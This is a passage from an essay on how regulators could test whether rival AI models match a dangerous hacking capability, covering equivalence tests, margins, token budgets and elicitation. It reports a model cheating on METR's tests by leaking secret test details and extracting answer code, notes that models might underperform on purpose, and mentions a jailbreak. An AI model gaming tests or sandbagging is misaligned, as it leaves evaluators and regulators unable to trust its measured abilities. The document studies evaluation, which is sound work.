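The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One is used to rule out that the rival is worse by *m* or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by *m* or more. With an observed difference *D* and a standard error *SE* (the typical size of the chance error in *D*), the tester calculates (*D* + *m*) / *SE* and (*m* − *D*) / *SE*. Both must exceed 1.645 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false conclusion. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −*m* and *m*.

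A non-inferiority test drops the upper half:

- Assumption to disprove: *d* ≤ −*m*
- Conclusion if the data disprove it: *d* > −*m*

This one-sided test fits a trigger better, because a rival much more capable than the reference also passes it. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, describes the opposite test, which shows only that an effect is smaller than some upper bound. A regulator could use that test to clear a firm by showing that *d* < −*m*.

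Take a margin of 20 points and the 2-in-10 and 3-in-10 results. *D* is −0.10 and *SE* is about 0.19. The first calculation gives 0.52 and the second 1.56, so neither reaches 1.645. The data fail to show that GPT-5.5 was equivalent to Mythos Preview, and also fail to show that it was no more than 20 points worse. (With so few attempts the formula is only approximate, but a better one would not rescue the result.)

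The expert tasks give a clearer answer. GPT-5.5 probably succeeded in 75 of its 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72 of its 105. On those counts, the 90% interval runs from GPT-5.5 being about 8 percentage points worse to about 13 points better. With a margin of 10 points, GPT-5.5 passes the non-inferiority test but fails the equivalence test, because it might be more than 10 points better. That possibility is no argument against binding OpenAI. The calculation is rough because it treats all attempts as independent, and five attempts at the same task are not.

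### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the rule's default. The results on The Last Ones would not have bound OpenAI under a rule that binds a rival only if it is shown to be non-inferior, but they would have under a rule that binds a rival unless it is shown to be worse by more than the margin.

If missing a capable model is much worse than restricting a harmless company, the regulator should restrict a company unless the evidence clears it. This default also gives a company with a weak model a reason to help with testing, because it may need more test attempts to be cleared. Under the opposite default, a company with a capable model would benefit from a small, noisy test. However, the government would be restricting a company without having shown that its model is dangerous, and a court may object. A temporary restriction with a deadline for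 testing would be easier to defend.

Kimi K3's results show that the choice of reference model matters too. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best US models UK AISI and CAISI reported had completed it seven and six times. Against the model with seven successes, the 90% interval puts Kimi K3 between 24 and 79 points behind, so it is cleared at a 20-point margin. Against the model with six, the interval starts at 15 points behind, so Kimi K3 isn't cleared. Against the first Mythos Preview, which had three successes, the data don't even show that Kimi K3 was worse.

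Small differences can also add up across a chain of comparisons. If model B scores within 10 points of model A, and model C within 10 points of B, C can be nearly 20 points from A. A regulator that always used the latest model bound by the rules as its reference could drift far from the original finding. It should compare every rival with the same fixed line.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because no formula supplies it. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to statistical methods, recommends asking what is the smallest difference anyone would care about. For lower back pain, measured on a 100 mm scale, researchers use 9 mm because patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" at that difference.

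Researchers on language models have chosen their margins for other reasons. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. It also reported results at 5 and 7 points for readers who prefer a looser standard. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how well models solve puzzles in English and in Korean, used 10 points. Four models had a statistically detectable gap between the languages, but the largest gap was 4.8 points, so the paper called them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". With enough data, a tester can detect differences too small to matter.

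For hacking, the smallest difference that matters depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts are independent and failures cost nothing but computing, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 9 attempts with a model that succeeds 30% of the time, 14 at 20%, and 29 at 10%. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, using the 10% model instead of the 30% one would cost about $1,700 more, which a serious criminal would hardly notice. At a success rate of 1%, though, the attacker needs 299 attempts, so the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more than the difference between 20% and 30%.

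If an attacker can keep retrying, a wide margin makes sense when success rates are moderate, and a narrow one when they are near zero. With a 20-point margin, a model that never succeeds would count as non-inferior to a reference model that succeeds 15% of the time. In a defended network, failed attempts set off alarms, and the attacker may get only one or two tries. The success rate of a single attempt then matters more, and a 20-point margin looks too generous.

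### How many attempts, and of what

The number of attempts depends mainly on the margin. Suppose both models truly succeed 30% of the time, and the regulator wants an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion, with a 5% risk of error on each one-sided test. Non-inferiority then takes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

attempts per model, where *p* is 0.3. For equivalence, 1.282 replaces 0.842, because both one-sided tests have to succeed and the permitted 20% chance of failure is split between them.

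| Margin | Attempts per model to show non-inferiority | Attempts per model to show equivalence | Cost of the equivalence test per model, at $85 an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 65 | 90 | about $7,700 |
| 10 points | 260 | 360 | about $30,600 |
| 5 points | 1,039 | 1,439 | about $122,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the work. These are also best cases, since they assume that the models are equally good. If the rival is truly at 20% and the reference at 30%, showing that the rival is within 20 points takes about 229 attempts per model, compared with 65. Singh notes that the requirement grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin, so the close cases, where a regulator most needs an answer, cost the most. (His own planning formula uses 0.842 for equivalence as well, which gives about 60% power when the models are equal, instead of the 80% he states.)

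Testing a rival against a fixed success rate takes fewer attempts than comparing it with a reference model. If the rule were "succeeds in at least 30% of attempts", with the same 20-point margin, the tester would need about 33 attempts with the rival and none with the reference model. A comparison takes more because the reference model's success rate is also uncertain. For example, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

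Even so, good tasks and time are much scarcer than money. The cost of 90 attempts, or even 360, would be small by the industry's standards, and a government could pay it. Even with a model five times as expensive as Opus 4.6, 90 attempts would cost under $40,000.

Running The Last Ones 90 times would pin down how often a model can defeat The Last Ones. It would say little about how the model would do on another network. Two kinds of variation are involved. A model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, and more attempts average this out. The gap between two models also changes from task to task, and more attempts at one task do nothing about that. For *T* tasks with *R* attempts each, the uncertainty in the average gap is roughly

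variance = *V*(task) / *T* + *V*(attempt) / (*T* × *R*)

With only one task, the first term stays the same however large *R* becomes. Suppose the gap between two models typically varies by 15 points from one network to another. A thousand attempts on one network would then leave an uncertainty of about ±30 points in the average gap across networks. Testing on ten networks would reduce it to about ±10 points. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published enough results on different ranges to replace them.

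Giving both models the same tasks helps because the tester can ignore those that both solve or both fail. The number of tasks needed then depends on how often the models disagree. Singh found a median disagreement of 12% between compressed models and their originals. Models from different companies probably disagree more. If they disagree on 20% of tasks, showing non-inferiority within 10 percentage points takes about 124 tasks, attempted once each. The capture-the-flag suite that UK AISI used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview has only 95. Showing non-inferiority within 20 points takes 31.

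Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reused runs of The Last Ones and scored them by nine milestones. This distinguishes a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails immediately. But it measures progress rather than success, so a regulator would have to decide whether getting two-thirds of the way through an attack is dangerous. It might be if the attacker can do the remaining third by hand.

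### CAISI's single scale

CAISI combines many tests into one number, which could in principle serve as a fixed line. Its method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then rescales the ability estimate, θ, so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

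CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and Opus 4.6 at 999 on a scale covering five fields, including hacking. The 261-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(261/400), or about 4.5, times those of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 4.5 to 1, a success rate of about 82%. GPT-5.5's success rate is about 33% on a task that Opus 4.6 solves 10% of the time, and about 98% on one that Opus 4.6 solves 90% of the time.

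The same gap in points corresponds to different gaps in success rates, depending on the rates, which is useful for setting a margin. A drop from 30% to 20% is about 94 points on this scale, and a drop from 11% to 1% is about 435. A margin of 100 points would therefore allow a larger difference between moderate success rates than between rates near zero, which is roughly what is needed when attackers can try repeatedly.

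The weakness of using a single number is that it implies that a model better at one task is better at all of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses a separate scale for hacking, contains a clear counterexample. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges. Whether GPT-5.5 had "the same" hacking ability as Mythos Preview depends on whether the danger lies in writing exploits or in solving puzzles of this kind. Results were even more uneven in CAISI (2025), where GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored almost the same on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench (65.6% and 66.7%), but far apart on another, Cybench (73.5% and 46.9%).

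A statistical model that estimates several abilities for each AI model can represent this. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch capabilities index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends a similar index to four axes. That fits better, but the regulator would have to say which axes count, a problem that a single number was supposed to solve.

The scale can also change. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that the quantities such methods extract depend strongly on the models and benchmarks used. CAISI's overall scale used 16 benchmarks in May and 15 in July. A law that set the threshold at 1,200 points would need to freeze the tasks and fix a few reference models. Otherwise, a company could cross the threshold because another company's model was added to the calculation.

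The choice of tests matters at least as much as the statistics. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On its own suite, CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite beforehand, as a regulator should, but it used "similar" without saying how large a difference that allowed. In July, CAISI called GLM-5.2's hacking ability "similar" to that of Opus 4.6, while UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. "Similar" is a reasonable description for readers, but a company facing a halt would be entitled to ask what it meant.

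### "Equivalent" and "similarly safe" in EU rules

The European Union's AI Act already has rules that depend on comparing models. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, its online text of the classification rule as of July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" high impact capabilities.

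The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when making that decision. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, such as the quality or size of the training data. Neither the article nor the recital sets a margin, specifies which tests count, or explains what happens when a model matches on some criteria but not others. A model could also qualify without equivalent abilities, because an equivalent impact is enough.

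The comparison is also with the frontier as a whole. The chairs who drafted the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that systemic risk concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that they expected it to cover between 5 and 15 companies. "Match or exceed" is the right one-sided form, but the class is too broad for a finding about hacking, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all be in it whatever their models could do to a computer network. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) called the standards for identifying risk "inchoate" in both the EU and the US in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a review of the rules written for the research organisation RAND. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators,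 and a margin would fit naturally there.

The Code of Practice instead uses comparison to lift duties. It is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, explains that a company can avoid this by demonstrating that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which requires comparable benchmark performance and similar characteristics, such as architecture. A company whose model counts as "similarly safe or safer" can also avoid publishing summaries of its safety reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

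This is in effect a non-inferiority test for safety, in which the company has to show that its model is no more dangerous than the reference. The burden of proof is on the company, as it would be under a rule that applied to rivals unless the evidence cleared them. Two testers could still disagree about what "comparable" means, since a 3-point difference may be trivial on one benchmark and serious on another.

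The requirement about characteristics makes the test hard to use between companies because, as the encyclopaedia article notes, a developer usually has that information only about its own models. OpenAI can compare a new model with its last one, but it can't inspect the architecture of Anthropic's. A regulator with access to both companies' models could make the comparison, but similar architecture would be weak evidence of similar hacking ability, because two models can share a design and differ greatly in training.

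### Whose threshold?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves thresholds to the companies by having each signatory define and justify its own tiers of systemic risk. Signatories must also gather outside information, for example by analysing what other models on the market can do, but that duty doesn't require two companies to put their tiers at the same level.

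In practice, developers' thresholds differ in type as well as level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of safety practices, describes xAI as tying release decisions to benchmark scores. At another company, a leadership team decides after a risk assessment whether to approve a model, test it further or halt its release. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model would enable someone to do. An outsider can check a benchmark score in an afternoon but can't repeat a leadership team's judgement.

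A shared rule starts with one company's finding. If the regulator applies that company's threshold to everyone, the strictest developer sets the threshold for the industry, and a developer that wants to slow its rivals can set it low. If the regulator judges each rival by its own threshold, a company can avoid the rule by writing a loose one. The remaining option is for the regulator to write a common threshold for each danger, including its tasks, margin and default, before any company reports a finding. Nobody had time to do that before Anthropic's announcement in April.

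## How much do results depend on the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities?

Even when a rule fixes its tasks, margin and default in advance, two testers can reach different conclusions about the same model, because some testers are better at drawing out what a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded effort would draw out.

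The confidence intervals in the last section cover chance and ignore this gap. If *d* is the true difference between the two models, as before, and each *g* is a model's elicitation gap in percentage points, then on average

observed difference = *d* − (*g* of rival − *g* of reference)

A comparison between two models stays accurate if the tester underestimates both by the same amount. But if the tester misses 25 points of ability in the rival and 5 in the reference model, an equally capable rival will look 20 points worse. Extra attempts only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. Under a shared rule, unequal underestimates are likely, because outsiders test the rivals with less access than the first developer had to its own model.

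Comparing every rival with a fixed line removes the effect of any gap between the reference model's measured and full abilities, but the rival's own gap still affects the result. If lawmakers set that line using the first developer's thorough testing, rivals tested less thoroughly will score below it too often.

### From prompts to further training

A tester starts with a prompt that describes the task, the available tools and what counts as success. UK AISI gives its staff a checklist covering prompting techniques, proper use of tools, and finding and fixing glaring failures. It treats the more intuitive and creative parts of the work as evolving norms, so two competent teams can reasonably do them differently.

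The next choice is the harness, the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so the harness has to run the model's commands, show it the results and decide how much of its earlier work the model can still see. A simple harness called ReAct lets the model act, look at the result and act again. In Triframe, which METR also uses, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

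The tester also sets the token budget and the number of attempts. The budget can go to one long run, in which the model can correct its mistakes, or to several short ones, any of which might succeed.

Finally, the tester can train the model further, for instance on solved examples of similar tasks or to stop it refusing. This requires much more access than the other steps and produces a slightly different model.

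A score from this testing is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better prompt or a bigger budget might turn a failure into a success. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, at least with that set-up. But chance or cheating can make a score too high, and the harness can do the work instead of the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small model that found every planted flaw in a target when researchers built a specialised pipeline around it, and almost none when they removed the handmade parts.

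What a model can do depends on how much effort someone puts into drawing out its abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* suggests that tests run on large budgets are informative about well-funded attackers, while tests run on small budgets are informative about attackers with little money. A regulator has to decide which attackers it is protecting people from before it can judge whether a test is adequate.

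### What a larger budget adds

UK AISI has measured the effect of token budgets better than anyone has measured the effects of the other steps. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. Older models had tended to stall early, so the limit hardly mattered. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and they solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

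Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. As an illustration, UK AISI wrote that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so success rises by about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17.5%. If the rule set the threshold at 20%, whether it bound the company would depend on the tester's choice of budget.

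A token limit lowers measured ability most on long tasks, which use the most tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. No model finished the simulated attack The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A regulator that capped its test at 10 million tokens in April would have recorded no completed attacks for Mythos Preview.

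Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit makes the models look closer in ability than they are. This could hide the difference between a rival that has crossed a threshold and one that hasn't. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator, so unskilled attackers could get the gain too. At the 50-million limit, a run on the shorter tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

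Outside hacking the picture is more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end), in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
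| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. By contrast, the gain on medical advice was tiny even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and less where feedback is missing or slow. If that's right, a large budget is essential for a hacking test but may add little to a test of written advice.

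Letting a model submit an answer, get a response and try again raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6.4 to 17.3 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. These scores count a task as solved if any submission was correct. This scoring rule is generous for exam questions, because a user wouldn't know which answer to trust, but fair for hacking, because the attacker can usually see that the break-in worked.

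### How much the harness and training matter

The evidence on harnesses is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the companies' own coding products beat METR's general harnesses. It compared them on a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code nor GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than with METR's software. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the estimate.

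*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found that the same model's success rate differed modestly between harnesses, by 0 to 8 points. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. That difference affects only the bill if the token budget is unlimited, but under a fixed limit the model scores lower in a wasteful harness because it runs out of tokens sooner.

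By contrast, Riegler and colleagues cite work in which one model's pass rate on 89 terminal tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. The results may differ because METR compared competent, professionally maintained harnesses, while a public ranking also includes poor ones. So the choice between good harnesses seems to matter little on coding tasks, but a bad one can lower scores enough to make a test misleading. Two years earlier, METR had found that two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than its own basic one with the same model.

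Further training had the largest effect in that early work. METR (2024) tested GPT-4 in its raw state, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and in two released versions. On 195 moderately easy tasks, OpenAI's training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions, which raised the rate to 38%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. METR tentatively concluded that it's hard to add much to a model that its developer has already trained well. The models are now very old, and UK AISI's results suggest that this conclusion no longer holds for hacking with large budgets. The finding about raw models still matters to a regulator that wants to test a rival's unreleased model early, because a checkpoint from before this training could look harmless but be weeks away from being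 dangerous.

Small shortfalls also multiply. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which a test gets nine settings slightly wrong. If each error leaves the model with 95% of its performance, all nine together leave it with 63%, or 39% if the figure for each is 90%. These aren't estimates, because real settings interact and one can make up for another, but they show how a tester could make no serious mistake and still miss a third of what a model can do.

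### One model, one day, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Its score measures how efficiently a model works out and completes each game compared with people. It provides the clearest recent example of a harness changing a result, though it doesn't measure a dangerous ability.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output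 tokens.

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
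| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher with the stronger harness than with the standard one. That gap exceeds the 20-point margin used in the last section, so the two results for the same model would not count as equivalent. Every run with the standard harness also cost more than the matching run with the stronger one.

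ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about misuse cares more about what users could get, and they get OpenAI's features. But to compare companies on that basis, it would have to run an adapter for each of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

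This effect is much larger than the ones METR found for coding products, probably because the games depend so heavily on memory. Long hacking operations do too, so a harness that suits one company's way of storing context could similarly lower the scores of other companies' models. No published test of The Last Ones or Zero Energy seems to have measured this effect.

### The time horizon that depended on cheating

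METR had a different difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon under three rules:

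- Counting cheating as failure, its usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Throwing out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of 270 hours would have put Sol far ahead of both. If a shared rule had used this measurement, OpenAI's legal position would have depended on how the regulator scored cheating.

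Each rule for scoring cheating has a bias. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may well have been able to. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Throwing out the attempts left METR with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks. Reading the answer key is poor evidence that a model can automate research, but breaking into the test's own files may be quite good evidence that it can hack.

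METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats, so cheating is partly a matter of elicitation. A tester with more time could close the loopholes, rewrite the instructions and run the tasks again. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on information from the company under test, which a regulator might hesitate to do.

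### Who gains from a low score?

Companies usually want high scores. OpenAI investigated Sol's poor result on the games because the result puzzled it, and its engineers knew which two settings to try. Outsiders had run the official harness without finding those settings. This is good evidence that developers are often the best people to draw out their own models' abilities.

A shared pause would reverse the motive, because a company facing a halt would do better to leave the 13.3% alone. Without falsifying anything, it could supply the model with no advice on how to run it, give outsiders an interface that omits the model's reasoning, or assign an inexperienced employee to help. For its test of Sol, METR received a set-up guide for Codex, a version of the model without safety restrictions, and access to the model's raw reasoning. A reluctant company could withhold any of these and cite confidentiality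 or a lack of staff.

Commercial pressure somewhat discourages a company from making only a weak effort to draw out its model's abilities. A company can't easily advertise a model as the best available while its test results look mediocre, and once the model is public, anyone can try to beat the official score. Neither check applies to an unreleased model. The model itself might also underperform on purpose, and the company's good faith wouldn't rule that out.

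The first developer has the opposite interest, since it would like its rivals' models to look equally capable. A similar case arose in June 2026, when a US export-control directive suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Riegler and colleagues recount that Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that got a model to find flaws in some code. The company responded that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It may have been right, but it was under a restriction that its rivals did not face, and there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other models could already do.

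If the first developer also supplies the harness, the test will probably suit its own model. This could happen even by accident. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe. A regulator that adopted either harness as its standard would have favoured one company.

### Four designs for equal effort

The simplest design is to run every model in the same harness with the same token limit. UK AISI does this for its time-horizon estimates, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It accepts that the low limit and simple harness understate what models can do, because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. A common harness takes little work and gives companies little influence over their own results. But it understates some models' abilities more than others', particularly those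 of new models and models that depend on their developer's own features. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that comparability doesn't guarantee full elicitation. Equal conditions are also hard to maintain. In the April comparison on The Last Ones, UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten runs at 100 million tokens and several older models only five.

Alternatively, each developer could draw out its own model's abilities while the regulator watches. This uses the best expertise and would have avoided the problem with the games. Scores would still be biased downwards for companies that want to escape the rule. Supervision can only partly correct this, because an inspector can see that a setting is on but may not know that a better one exists. The regulator could require companies to use at least the settings they ship to customers, and could penalise a company if outsiders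 later got much more out of the same model under the same limits. The regulator would also need to control the publication of its own findings. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says that they didn't change its conclusions, but also that the public shouldn't rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

A regulator could instead hire outside teams with no stake in the result and give each the same resources. The results would still be biased towards whichever models the teams know best. METR acknowledged a similar bias in 2024, when it did most of its development on GPT-4 agents and largely reused the same techniques on GPT-3.5. Having the teams swap models halfway would reduce this bias.

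Testers also have to choose whether to give each model equal money or equal tokens. At the prices UK AISI gave for The Last Ones, the money for one attempt with Opus 4.6 would buy about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing the models at equal tokens would therefore favor the expensive one, from the point of view of an attacker with a fixed budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power can make up for it by using roughly 25 times as much when it runs, though only up to a plateau and less well on long, hard tasks. For misuse by outsiders, equal money seems the better standard. Regulators could also report results at equal tokens, since prices change.

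In the most thorough design, the regulator itself trains each rival's model further. This overcomes refusals, poor prompting and a developer's half-hearted preparation. The regulator needs the model's weights or something close to them, and METR's experience with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service suggests that restricted fine-tuning access may not be enough. The results can overstate a model's current abilities, because they measure what it could become. That is the right thing to measure for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can also train it further. OpenAI trained its own open-weight gpt-oss models in this way to estimate the worst case. For a closed model, it's much less obviously fair to impose requirements on a company because of an ability that no customer can reach, unless theft of the weights is a serious concern.

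These designs work best together. A regulator could start with a common harness for every rival, let each developer submit a better set-up, and count the higher score. Developers who want to be cleared would have no reason to submit one, so an outside team should then look for a better set-up for any model that scores just below the threshold. Taking the best of many results favours lucky ones, so the regulator should rerun the winning set-up on new tasks before relying on its score.

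### Making effort visible

Voluntary reporting has a poor record. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. Only 21.2% of the full papers that tested reasoning models specified whether reasoning was on or off, and only 18.4% of all full papers included the test date. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI testing bodies, treats elicitation experiments as a distinct part of running an evaluation, alongside protocol design. A regulator could go further and require disclosure before using any result in a decision.

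The most useful thing to publish would be a curve of success against tokens, with the point where testing stopped. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* offers a way to measure whether the curve has flattened:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

This is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold larger budget if it kept improving at the same pace, and the paper treats anything under 1 point as weak growth. In the illustration above, where a model goes from 5% to 30%, the figure is about 18 points, so the regulator should keep raising the budget. All ten models in the paper's capture-the-flag tests were still above 1 point at 50 million tokens. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would let a tester stop once a bigger budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

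Besides the curve, a regulator could publish the exact model version, the harness and its memory settings, the number of attempts, the money and staff time spent on each model, and who chose the prompts. It should say which rule for scoring cheating counts, then give results under every plausible rule, as METR did. Running an older, well-understood model through the same process would show whether the testers could reproduce its known score. The tasks and the most effective attack prompts should stay confidential, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train for the test.

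The regulator would still need an allowance for whatever it missed. Suppose the rule sets the threshold at a 30% success rate with a 20-point margin, so a company must show that its model succeeds less than 10% of the time to be cleared. At 95% confidence, that takes 29 failures in a row. If the regulator thinks better elicitation might add 8 points, the gain from METR's improvements in 2024, the company must show a rate below 2%, which takes 149 failures in a row. With an allowance of 36 points, the size of the harness effect on GPT-6 Astra, even a model that always failed could not be cleared.

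## Does a finding about biology in one model carry over to its rivals' models?

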